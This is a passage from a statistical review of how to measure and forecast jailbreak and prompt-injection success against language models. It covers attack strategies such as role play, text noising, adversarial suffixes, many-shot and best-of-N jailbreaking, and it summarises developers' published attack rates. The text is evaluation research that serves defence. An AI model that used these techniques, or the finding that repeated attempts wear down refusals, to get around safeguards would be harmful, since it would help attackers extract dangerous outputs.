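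Ford and colleagues' main claim is that attacks based on wording are less effective in Spanish, while harmful images are more effective. They report an odds ratio of 0.45 for role play in Spanish, but their detailed comparisons show that this is again an interaction relative to a reference, here adding noise. Role play had 3.2 times the odds of success of adding noise in English and 1.5 times in Spanish, and 0.45 is the ratio of the Spanish figure to the English one. Role play's advantage over adding noise therefore shrank in Spanish, which could happen even if role play worked equally well in both languages. The overall success rate was also lower in Spanish (22.6%, against 27.8% in English), so an absolute fall for role play is plausible, but the odds ratio alone doesn't establish it.

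### Repeated runs and clusters of similar prompts

Both multimodal studies collected a single response per prompt, model and condition, so they can't distinguish a model's consistent weakness on a prompt from a chance result. In *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025) ran every prompt 25 times. They studied prompt injection, in which text in the input makes a model depart from its intended behaviour.

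Their model also handles test sets that contain many near-copies of the same prompt. A separate language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm groups prompts with similar embeddings into S clusters. All prompts in a cluster share one success probability, and the overall success rate is the average of the cluster probabilities.

Suppose a test set has ten prompts. Eight are variations on one theme and succeed 90% of the time, while the other two are unrelated to that theme or to each other and succeed 10% of the time. The average over prompts is 74%, but if the eight variations count as one cluster and the other two prompts as one each, the average over the three clusters is 37%.

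Llewellyn and colleagues give S a prior centred on about half the number of prompts, rather than choosing a single value. They draw many values from this prior and weight each by how well the resulting clusters explain the observed successes, so the final interval includes uncertainty about the grouping. Within a cluster, a uniform prior combined with s successes in n runs gives a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) posterior.

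They tested the model by predicting results for prompts left out of the fit. For all four attacks on both models, clustering gave better predictions than assuming that every prompt had the same success probability. That is a weak baseline when prompts differ as much as they did in the multimodal studies. An ordinary random effect for each prompt would have been a harder test.

The model also pools less than the term "hierarchical" implies. Every cluster has the same uniform prior, which doesn't adapt to the data, so estimates for sparse clusters are pulled towards 50% rather than towards the average of the other clusters. A one-prompt cluster with no successes in 25 runs gets an estimated rate of 1/27, or 3.7%, which could be several times the true rate for attacks that rarely succeed.

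Llewellyn and colleagues then compared Transformers, the standard design for language models, with Mamba, a newer design. They used nine models in three groups with matching training data and reported 90% credible intervals.

Including the intervals made some differences less certain. In the first group, Mamba and its successor Mamba-2 seemed slightly more likely than the others to output raw terminal control codes, but the result for Mamba-2 was inconclusive. The intervals still supported other differences. In the second group, Mamba was more vulnerable to this attack than the comparable Transformer. Transformers were generally more vulnerable to an attack that asks for endless repetition and more resistant to one that hides instructions in a translation task.

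One Transformer, transformerpp-2.7b, did not follow the pattern on several attacks. This matters because the intervals cover variation between responses and prompts, but not between models of the same design. With nine models, the sample size for a claim about designs is at most nine, however many times each prompt is run. Comparing models with similar mathematical ability led to different conclusions.

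### Regression on the capability gap

Regression can also use a continuous property of the models as a predictor. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how success depends on the gap in ability between the attacker, the model that writes the attack, and the target, the model that receives it. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, covering 29 targets, using four attacks and 50 HarmBench requests. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and each pair's score was its highest success rate across the attacks.

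They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and defined the gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

For each target they then fitted a straight line,

logit(success rate) = kδ + b.

The median line had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. It predicts a success rate of 31% when attacker and target are equally capable, 72% when δ is 1, and 7% when δ is −1. For example, an attacker that scores 62% would succeed on about 9% of requests against a target that scores 80%.

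Panfilov and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 for the curve showing how the highest success rate achieved against each target falls as the target's own score rises, not for the lines above. This means that the curve explains 83% of the variance in those highest success rates, but the fit leaves out four early Llama models that were much more robust than their scores would predict. The curve from the Qwen2.5 targets closely matched results on closed-source reasoning models that were not used to fit it, which is a better test of the gap model than the R².

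The points also differ in precision. With 50 requests, the log-odds of a 2% success rate have a standard error of about 1.0, compared with 0.28 for a 50% rate. An unweighted regression would give both points the same weight, although much of the forecast concerns low rates.

The authors use the median line to predict how well human testers will do against future models. They assume a human would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro and predict a success rate of 31% against an equally capable model and about 11% against one that scores 95%. They conclude that human testing will become less effective as models improve.

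The direction of this forecast seems plausible, but the numbers depend on several assumptions. Each line comes from holding the target fixed and changing the attacker, whereas the forecast holds the attacker fixed and changes the target. These are equivalent only if making the target more capable has the same effect as making the attacker less capable. More capable targets may also have had better safety training, so the regression can't show how much of their resistance comes from capability.

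The scale also causes problems near the top, where a rise in the target's score from 95% to 97% would cut the predicted odds of success by a factor of 2.5, though it reflects only two more correct answers per hundred. New attack methods could also change the line. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attacks shift the curve and make it steeper, and they acknowledge that a weak model trained specifically to attack others might not fit the pattern. The line therefore describes the attacks they tested on the models of the time, and forecasts for later models need to be checked against new data.

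### Where the formula fails

A term that is linear in log-odds can only rise or fall steadily. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time at a low temperature, 20% at a medium one and 5% at a high one, the fitted slope is zero, and the evaluator might conclude that temperature has no effect. If an attack suddenly starts to work after the fourth round, the fit would show a gradual rise in success.

Leaving out interactions can also hide a ridge, where an attack works only at particular combinations of settings. The four bijection cells discussed earlier had success rates of 6% and 5% with 18 unchanged letters, and 1% and 17% with 26. A logistic regression without an interaction gives about 3% and 8% with 18 letters, and 4% and 14% with 26. It predicts that the second example helps at both letter counts, when it helped at only one. Adding the interaction corrects the fit here, but in a larger grid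 the evaluator has to know which terms to add. Gaussian processes avoid this problem because they don't fix the shape of the relationship in advance.

The coefficients are also hard to interpret when expert testers choose the settings. In the multimodal studies, the testers picked a strategy for each scenario. If they used role play mainly where they expected it to work, the role-play coefficient reflects their judgment as well as the effect of role play. Adjusting for the type of harm removes only part of this confounding. Assigning strategies to requests at random, or running every strategy on every request, would remove it.

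A random effect lets the evaluator generalise from the tested requests to a wider population only if those requests resemble a random sample from it. 26 people wrote the 363 scenarios following the same instructions, so a small standard error does not show that the estimate holds for requests those people would never have written.

The normal distribution is also an assumption. It gives every request a nonzero chance of success, but a model might never comply with certain requests. With one run per request, the data can barely distinguish a success probability of zero from one of 0.1%, a difference that matters if an attacker can make many attempts.

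## How success changes with more attempts and more effort

An attack with only a 0.1% chance of success on a single attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. It is rarely practical for evaluators to run that many attempts, so they measure success over a few and extrapolate.

### From one attempt to many

ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, its expected value follows from the formula given earlier for a single request:

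ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − p)^N],

where E is the average over requests.

Putting the average success probability into the formula, which gives 1 − (1 − E[p])^N, overstates ASR@N whenever N is above 1 and p varies between requests. This happens because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, and the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average (Jensen's inequality). Easy requests succeed early, so extra attempts on them add nothing, while hard requests remain unlikely to succeed on each new attempt.

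The table shows the size of the error for the Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution used earlier, which has an average p of 10%.

| Attempts | True ASR@N | Shortcut with average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 100 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 93% | almost 100% |

Requests that have failed many times are mostly hard ones. If success probabilities follow a Beta(α, β) distribution across requests, a request that has failed n times has an average success probability of α/(α + β + n) on the next attempt. In the example, this falls from 10% on the first attempt to about 0.5% after 100 failures.

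An evaluator with at least N runs per request can estimate ASR@N without extrapolating. If c of a request's n runs succeeded, the chance that a random subset of N runs contains at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, N)/C(n, N), where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N runs from n. With 3 successes in 100 runs, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 27%. Averaging these chances over requests gives an unbiased estimate of ASR@N.

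### Why failures can follow a power law

For a Beta(α, β) distribution, the average failure rate after N attempts has an exact form:

E[(1 − p)^N] = Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / (Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. As N grows, Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) approaches N^−α, so the failure rate approaches

C × N^−α, with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

This is a power law, a straight line of slope −α on log-log axes. It arises because the requests that still have not succeeded after N attempts are mainly those with p below about 1/N. Near zero, the Beta density is proportional to p^(α−1), so the share of requests with p below 1/N is proportional to N^−α.

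Making a hundred times as many attempts cuts the failure rate by a factor of 10 when α = 0.5, but by a factor of only about 3 when α = 0.25. The long-run curve therefore depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero, and a small evaluation provides little information about those requests.

### The 2024 power laws

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, observed this kind of curve before there was a statistical model for it. They made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests, with random changes to the prompt each time, and fitted

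−log(ASR@N) = aN^−b.

When ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) is almost equal to the failure rate, so this formula has the same tail as the Beta model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000.

The researchers then fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000, or to 7,200 for image and audio inputs. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates, which suggests that failures on those models fell faster than a fixed power law would imply. Part of the error may come from the resampling method, so the researchers tried to modify it.

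Judge errors also affected the shape of some curves. The search on each request stopped at the first apparent success. If a human reviewer later reclassified that response as harmless, the request counted as a failure even though it had attempts left. Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this.

Another 2024 paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil and colleagues, fitted power laws in the number of worked examples placed in the prompt. The Beta derivation does not explain that result, because it covers repeated attempts with the same p, and adding examples changes p. When Hughes and colleagues combined added examples with repeated attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate fell from about 6,000 to 274. A curve in N therefore applies only to the configuration that produced it.

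### SABER: forecasting from 100 attempts per request

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABER, a forecasting method based on the Beta model. The evaluator makes n attempts on each request and counts the successes k. SABER then finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely under a beta-binomial distribution. This accounts for the noise in each count, which fitting a Beta distribution directly to the observed rates k/n would ignore.

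The version that worked best in most tests starts from the measured value of ASR@n and uses only α for the extrapolation:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if ASR@100 is 80% and α is 0.5, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.20 × 0.1^0.5 = 94%. Anchoring the forecast to a measured point removes the constant C, which depends on β. It also corrects some of the error if the true distribution is not exactly Beta.

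Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges, giving 12 combinations. It predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The baseline, which put each request's observed rate k/n into 1 − (1 − k/n)^N, had an average error of 12.04 points.

The baseline does badly because it predicts that a request with no observed successes will never succeed. A request with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, but a more than 99% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

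Some of the 12 combinations were easy to forecast because nearly every request eventually succeeded. SABER still did better than the baseline on the seven with a true ASR@1000 below 98%, with an average error of 2.3 points compared with 17.2. Its largest error was 6 points, when it forecast 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of its 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. This is not strong evidence of bias because the combinations share requests and models, but the errors in the 2024 forecasts were in the same direction.

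The ranking of attacks depended on the number of attempts in these experiments too. Against GPT-4.1-mini, generating adversarial suffixes had a higher ASR@1 than randomly changing the text, but random changes overtook it at 15 attempts.

SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target rate. Starting from ASR@100 = 80%, reaching 95% means cutting the failure rate by a factor of 4. That takes 1,600 attempts if α is 0.5 and 25,600 if α is 0.25. The formula therefore implies that risk grows more slowly when α is small, although Feng and colleagues describe a small α as a sign of rapidly growing risk. In their tests, reaching 95% took 484 attempts per request with one attack, compared with SABER's prediction of 466, and 320 with another, compared with a prediction of 382.

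Automated judges produced all of these success rates, so SABER forecasts how often the judge will flag at least one of N attempts as a success. The forecast includes false successes, which accumulate as N grows.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

SABER assumes the attacker repeats a known set of requests. A developer may instead want to know whether any of the many different queries users will send could get a dangerous answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this from a much smaller sample of queries.

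They call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, which is the same as p for that query. For an evaluation with m queries, the method has three steps:

1. Estimate p for every query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
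3. Extend the line to find the score that only one in n queries would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. It implies that −log p for the riskiest of n queries falls as a power of n. Suppose p is about one in a million for the riskiest of 100 queries and one in ten thousand for the riskiest of 1,000. Using base-10 logarithms, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds. The next two tenfold increases reduce it to about 2.7 and 1.8, so the forecast for p is about 0.2% at 10,000 queries and 1.7% at 100,000.

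Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the riskiest query, including some that started from only 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. A factor of ten is still a wide margin. If the forecast success rate is 0.1%, an attacker who finds the riskiest query could need anywhere from about 100 to about 10,000 attempts.

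The direction of the errors matters for safety. This method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores underestimated it in 72%. The simpler method fits typical queries, which may be a poor guide to the extreme ones.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling. This misses other wordings of the same answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. Sampling takes a lot of compute, which the researchers suggest reducing by dropping low-risk queries early or by importance sampling, which generates rare outputs more often and corrects for this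 afterwards.

The same extrapolation gives the chance that at least one of n different queries succeeds when the model answers each once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even when no single query succeeds reliably, so a developer who checks only the riskiest query could miss this risk.

### Does one exponent last?

SABER and the 2024 fit both assume that the exponent is constant as N grows. Small differences in the curve's shape can greatly change long extrapolations. The next table compares four invented curves with the same failure rate and slope at 100 attempts, so they would be hard to tell apart in an evaluation that stopped there.

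| Shape beyond 100 attempts | Failures at 100 | Failures at 1,000 | Failures at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 20% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Log-normal success probabilities | 20% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Exponential | 20% | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| Power law, but 5% of requests can never succeed | 20% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Two theories borrowed from physics predict that the exponent does change. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, represent a language model as a spin glass, a system of many interacting two-state elements whose energy landscape has many valleys. Some valleys stand for unsafe responses. Adding an adversarial string to the prompt acts like a magnetic field that pulls the system towards them. With a weak field, the failure rate falls as a power law, while with a strong field it falls exponentially. They combine the two in one formula,

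−log(ASR@N) = C × N^−ν × e^(−μN),

where μ measures the strength of the exponential part.

They fitted this formula to results from two Llama models attacked with adversarial strings of different lengths. Longer strings tended to give larger values of both ν and μ, as the theory predicts. However, the proof for the strong field only shows that failures fall no faster than exponentially, which is also true of a power law. The claim that they do fall exponentially relies on a simulation with 24 elements and on the fits to language models. The physics may not be needed to explain those fits. If a long string raises every request's success probability to at least 1%, the failure rate after N attempts can be no higher than 0.99^N, whatever the mechanism.

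Biroli proposes a trap model, in which a harmful response has to cross two barriers. One barrier, a, belongs to the request, and the other, h, depends on the random variation of the prompt. At temperature T, the success probability is

p = min(1, e^(−a − h/T)).

The request barriers follow a normal distribution, and the variation barriers follow an exponential distribution whose rate differs between requests. The model has five parameters. Averaged over variations, success probabilities are approximately log-normal across requests, meaning their logarithms follow a normal distribution. A log-normal distribution has fewer values very close to zero than any Beta distribution, so the failure rate falls increasingly steeply on logarithmic axes. In Biroli's data, the local exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred.

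The model separates two sources of variance that ordinary repeated attempts mix together: differences between variations of a prompt, and differences between responses to the same variation. With N variations and M responses to each,

ASR@(N, M) = 1 − E_requests[(E_variations[(1 − p)^M])^N].

Suppose a request succeeds on 2% of attempts. This could mean that every variation of the request succeeds 2% of the time, or that 2% of variations always succeed and the rest never do. With one response to each of 100 variations, the chance of at least one success is 87% in both cases. With 100 responses to one variation, it is 87% in the first case but 2% in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires a nested design, with several responses to each variation.

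Real attacks seem to fall between these extremes. When Hughes and colleagues sent prompts that had already succeeded again, about 20% of the new responses were harmful. If the choice of variation made no difference, other variations of the same request would succeed just as often, but for hard requests their success rate was far lower.

Biroli fitted the trap model to results from up to 100 variations and predicted the failure rate at up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for SABER's Beta model. These results are consistent with SABER's small reported errors, which Feng and colleagues measured in percentage points of success. If the true failure rate is 1%, a forecast of 1.9% is off by nearly a factor of two but by less than one percentage point. Either model may be good enough for predicting whether most requests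 will eventually succeed. The difference matters more for estimating how many attempts the hardest requests will take.

The two theories also disagree about why a curve becomes exponential. Halder and colleagues attribute the change to the strength of the adversarial string, while Biroli attributes it to the limited number of requests in the test set. Once N is large enough, nearly all the remaining failures come from the single hardest request, and its failure rate falls as (1 − p)^N, which is exponential. A larger test set will usually contain harder requests, so the change should happen at a larger N. Biroli found this when he compared random subsets of different sizes.

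That result doesn't refute Halder and colleagues, because most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the input, and his model does not cover attacks that optimise a string step by step. A direct test would use one target model with several string lengths and several sizes of test set, for example 100, 400 and 1,600 requests. It would also need enough runs per request to show whether long strings remove the very small success probabilities. If the exponential part starts later as the test set grows, Biroli's explanation is right for that attack. If the starting point depends on string length and doesn't move as requests are added, the evidence favours Halder and colleagues.

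It would also need reliable labels. A judge that sometimes flags safe responses gives every request an apparent success probability above zero, which alone can make the curve exponential. In Biroli's human audit of responses from one Qwen model, only 14% of the responses flagged by one judge, Granite Guardian, were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. The hardest request began to dominate at about 100 attempts with Granite Guardian's labels, but only beyond 10,000 with labels from the HarmBench classifier.

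### What developers report

Some developers now publish success rates for more than one number of attempts, mainly for prompt injection. For prompt injection, the unit is a test scenario, such as a web page with hidden instructions, rather than a harmful request. The next table shows results Anthropic has reported for its Claude models and the shortcut's predictions based on the single-attempt rate.

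| Model and test | 1 attempt | More attempts | Shortcut with average p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |

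The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. With safeguards on, the success rate against Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts was 57.1%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The same comparison gives success rates at 15 attempts for other developers' models, including 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

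In every row, the observed rate is below the shortcut's prediction, as expected if some scenarios are harder than others. But two points are too few to extrapolate far. A Beta distribution fitted to the Opus 5 figures gives an ASR@1000 of about 8% to 23%, depending only on whether the 0.2% was rounded from 0.25% or from 0.15%.

Some published per-attempt success rates look like ASR@N. In one browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment but reported the share of individual attempts that succeeded, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If attempts were independent and each environment had the same number, the share of environments with at least one success could be anywhere from 1.4%, if every attempt succeeded in a few environments and none did in the rest, to 76%, if all environments were equally vulnerable.

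The type of deployment can matter as much as the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded in a coding environment, and 2.09% succeeded with safeguards.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate alone doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Reporting the attack success rate within 1, 10 and 100 attempts (ASR@1, ASR@10 and ASR@100) for the same requests would show this.

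### From a success curve to a risk estimate

Attempts take time, and a long delay may make attackers give up. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) use this effect of delay to connect test results with expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. Theirs, written with researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm.

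The developer first hires a red team to attack the system and get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. Each answer scores between 0 and 1 depending on how helpful it is compared with an unprotected model's answer. For each red team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. The developer then combines and extrapolates these curves to estimate E(r), the total time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards on r requests.

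An "uplift model" then turns this delay into risk:

annual risk = a × D × average chance that an attempt succeeds.

Here an attempt means a person's whole effort to cause the harm, a is the number of such attempts per year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The average is over how long different people are willing to spend. Someone who could make Q requests per day to the unprotected model would need r/Q days to make r requests, and r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same point with safeguards. The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model.

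Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year, lasting 100 days on average. Every 10 days of work adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success with the unprotected model and 0.2 points with no model. The expected number of successes is then 1 per year with the unprotected model and 0.2 with none. If evading the safeguards takes as long as the work, attackers make half as much progress, and the expected number is 0.5. The safeguards therefore cut the model's uplift from 0.8 to 0.3 successes per year. If evasion took nine times as long as the work, the same calculation would give 0.1 successes, fewer than with no model. Attackers would presumably stop using the model at that point, so the uplift should count as zero rather than -0.1.

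An evaluator who knows how long each attempt takes can calculate the delay from a curve in N, but the average delay is a poor summary. In the Beta(0.5, 4.5) example, half of requests succeed within about 13 attempts and 90% within about 420, yet the mean number of attempts needed is infinite because a few requests have success probabilities extremely close to zero. The mean is infinite for any Beta distribution with α of 1 or less.

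The number of answers an attacker needs also matters. Although ASR@100 is 80%, an attacker who needs answers to ten unrelated requests would get all ten only about 10% of the time with 100 attempts on each. With 1,000 attempts on each, the chance rises to about 50%. The uplift model assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. In practice they might skip a difficult request or find the answer elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say developers can choose conservative values. They also call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one of several possible paths.

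### When extrapolation fails

Account bans make N a less reliable guide to risk, because an attacker may be banned before making N attempts. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 2% chance of a ban. A request with p = 1% would then succeed before a ban only about 34% of the time, whereas with unlimited attempts it would eventually succeed. If the attacker can open another account, a ban only delays them. They would lose about two accounts on average before succeeding, so if each took five hours to replace, bans would add about ten hours.

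Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest measuring bans separately. In the main test, the developer tells red team members when they would have been banned and adds to their recorded time instead of banning them, so bans don't interrupt the search for weaknesses. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. Other responses can change p. For example, OpenAI treats accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively, so later attempts from such an account may be less likely to succeed than earlier ones.

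SABER, the trap model and the rare-behaviour forecasts all assume that new attempts come from the same distribution as the old ones. An attacker who learns from refusals can raise the success probability p over time, which would make the forecasts too low. Counting each whole search as one attempt restores the assumption, but fitting a curve then takes many separate searches. Measuring success against time spent, as in the safety case, at least includes the learning that happens during the test.

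No curve fitted before release can predict the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any request. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuing red-team tests after release and fixing problems before the estimated risk crosses the limit. In their example simulation, risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that could respond within one month would be fast enough. The three-month figure depends on invented parameters, and the authors accept that this approach would not work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

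Requests with p near zero can make forecasts inaccurate even if attackers never adapt. For Opus 4.5, a Beta distribution that matches the success rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts 85% at 100 attempts, but the reported rate was 63%. This may be because some scenarios almost never succeed, or because repeated attempts on the same scenario were too similar to count as independent.

A statistical model could include a separate share of requests that never succeed, but a short test can't estimate that share well. Under the stricter labels in Biroli's experiment, up to 43 of 400 requests never succeeded. He kept them as censored observations, meaning that their success probabilities were known only to be low, and did not set those probabilities to zero. Extra attempts on such requests help the extrapolation more than extra attempts on requests that already succeed often, because they show whether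 the failure rate keeps falling or levels off.

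## Emulators: predicting success at untested settings

An emulator predicts the success probability, with an interval, at settings the evaluator has not tested. The evaluator fits it to a limited number of runs, as with a regression, but does not have to assume that each setting affects the log-odds linearly.

Scientists and engineers developed emulators for computer simulations that take too long to run at every setting of interest. Many of these simulations are stochastic, meaning they give different outputs for the same inputs. Sürer (2025), in *Batch Sequential Experimental Design for Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models*, gives nuclear dynamics, an Ebola epidemic and populations of mitochondrial DNA as examples and notes that such simulations need many runs to separate signal from noise.

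A language model under attack resembles a stochastic simulation. The evaluator chooses the inputs, pays for every run, gets varying results from the same configuration, and has no formula for the average result. The amount of noise also changes between configurations. But most simulations produce a number, while a judged response is usually a success or a failure, and the choice of requests adds a second source of variation. Simulation results also often vary smoothly because the underlying equations do, but smoothness is not guaranteed for a language model.

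Emulators are well established for simulations, but their use on attacks has mostly only been proposed. No published study appears to have modeled jailbreak success over a range of attack settings with an emulator that uses replicates and lets the noise vary by setting. The closest applications are to toxic text, language model tuning, and differences in vulnerability between models.

### Gaussian processes

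Most emulators use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any list of settings have a joint normal distribution. The evaluator specifies the function's mean and a kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between its values at settings x and x′. Given results at some settings, the usual formulas for conditional normal distributions give a prediction and a variance at every other setting. This method is also called kriging.

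A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

The kernel variance τ² controls how far the function tends to move from its mean. The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the function can change. The function's values at two points one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. When there are several settings, each usually has its own length scale. A very long length scale means the setting makes little difference over the range tested.

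*Design of Experiments for Emulations* (Deng, Kang and Lin, 2025) lists this kernel and the Matérn kernel among the most popular. The Matérn kernel allows rougher functions, so it may be the safer choice for modeling attack success rates.

In their standard form, both kernels assume the function is equally smooth everywhere. A surface with a sharp ridge, such as the 36-cell bijection grid on Llama-3.1-8B, violates this assumption. A length scale short enough to follow the ridge leaves the emulator very uncertain between tested settings elsewhere, while a longer one flattens the ridge.

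### A model for success counts

A Gaussian process can take any value, so it can't describe a probability directly. The evaluator can apply it to the log-odds instead. If s of n runs succeed at setting x, the model is

s ~ Binomial(n, p(x)), logit p(x) = f(x), f ~ Gaussian process.

This replaces the linear formula of a logistic regression with a flexible function f. The binomial part also gives 12 successes in 20 runs less weight than 120 in 200.

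The binomial likelihood has no exact solution in combination with a Gaussian process, so software approximates it or draws random samples from the posterior distribution. For a calculation by hand, a simpler approach is to convert each count to a smoothed log-odds,

ln((s + 0.5)/(n − s + 0.5)),

with an approximate variance of

1/(s + 0.5) + 1/(n − s + 0.5).

The added halves keep the log-odds finite when every run fails or every run succeeds.

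### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests one request at two values of a setting, scaled so that these values are 0 and 1, and wants to predict the success rate at 0.5.

| | Setting 0 | Setting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 4 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Smoothed log-odds | −1.299 | 0.386 |
| Approximate variance | 0.283 | 0.198 |

The evaluator chooses a prior mean of 0, a kernel variance of 2 and a length scale of 1. The calculation then has four steps.

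1. Find the covariances. The function's values at 0 and 1 have a covariance of 2 × e^(−1/2) = 1.213. The midpoint is half a unit from each tested setting, so its covariance with each is 2 × e^(−1/8) = 1.765.
2. Add the noise. Each observation has a total variance equal to the kernel variance plus its own noise variance, which gives 2.283 at setting 0 and 2.198 at setting 1. The determinant of the covariance matrix is 2.283 × 2.198 − 1.213² = 3.545.
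3. Calculate the weights. Setting 0 gets 1.765 × (2.198 − 1.213)/3.545 = 0.490, and setting 1 gets 1.765 × (2.283 − 1.213)/3.545 = 0.533. Setting 1 has slightly more weight because its log-odds are less noisy.
4. Combine them. The predicted log-odds are 0.490 × (−1.299) + 0.533 × 0.386 = −0.43. The variance is 2 − 1.765 × (0.490 + 0.533) = 0.19, so the standard deviation is 0.44.

The predicted log-odds are −0.43, with a 95% interval of −1.30 to 0.43. As a probability, the prediction is 39%, with an interval of 21% to 61%. Using the binomial likelihood with the Laplace approximation also gives 39%, with an interval of 21% to 60%.

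The same steps give predictions at other settings.

| Setting | Prediction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (4 of 20 observed) | 26% | 12% to 48% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 21% to 61% |
| 1 (12 of 20 observed) | 56% | 36% to 74% |
| 3 | 54% | 7% to 95% |

At the tested settings, the predictions are 26% and 56%, compared with observed rates of 20% and 60%. Each observation pulls the prediction at the other setting towards it, and the prior pulls both predictions towards 50%. At setting 3, the data have almost no influence, so the interval is close to the prior's, which runs from 6% to 94%.

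A prior mean of 0 in log-odds therefore implies that an untested configuration succeeds about half the time, which would badly overstate the success rate of most attacks on a well-defended model. A better prior mean would be the average log-odds from earlier experiments, or a value estimated along with the other parameters.

The interval at the midpoint also depends on the length scale, which two tested settings can't determine. With a length scale of 0.3, the prediction would be 45% and the interval 6% to 92%, so the runs at 0 and 1 would provide almost no information about the midpoint. Software usually estimates the length scale by maximum likelihood and then treats it as known, which makes the intervals too narrow when few settings have been tested.

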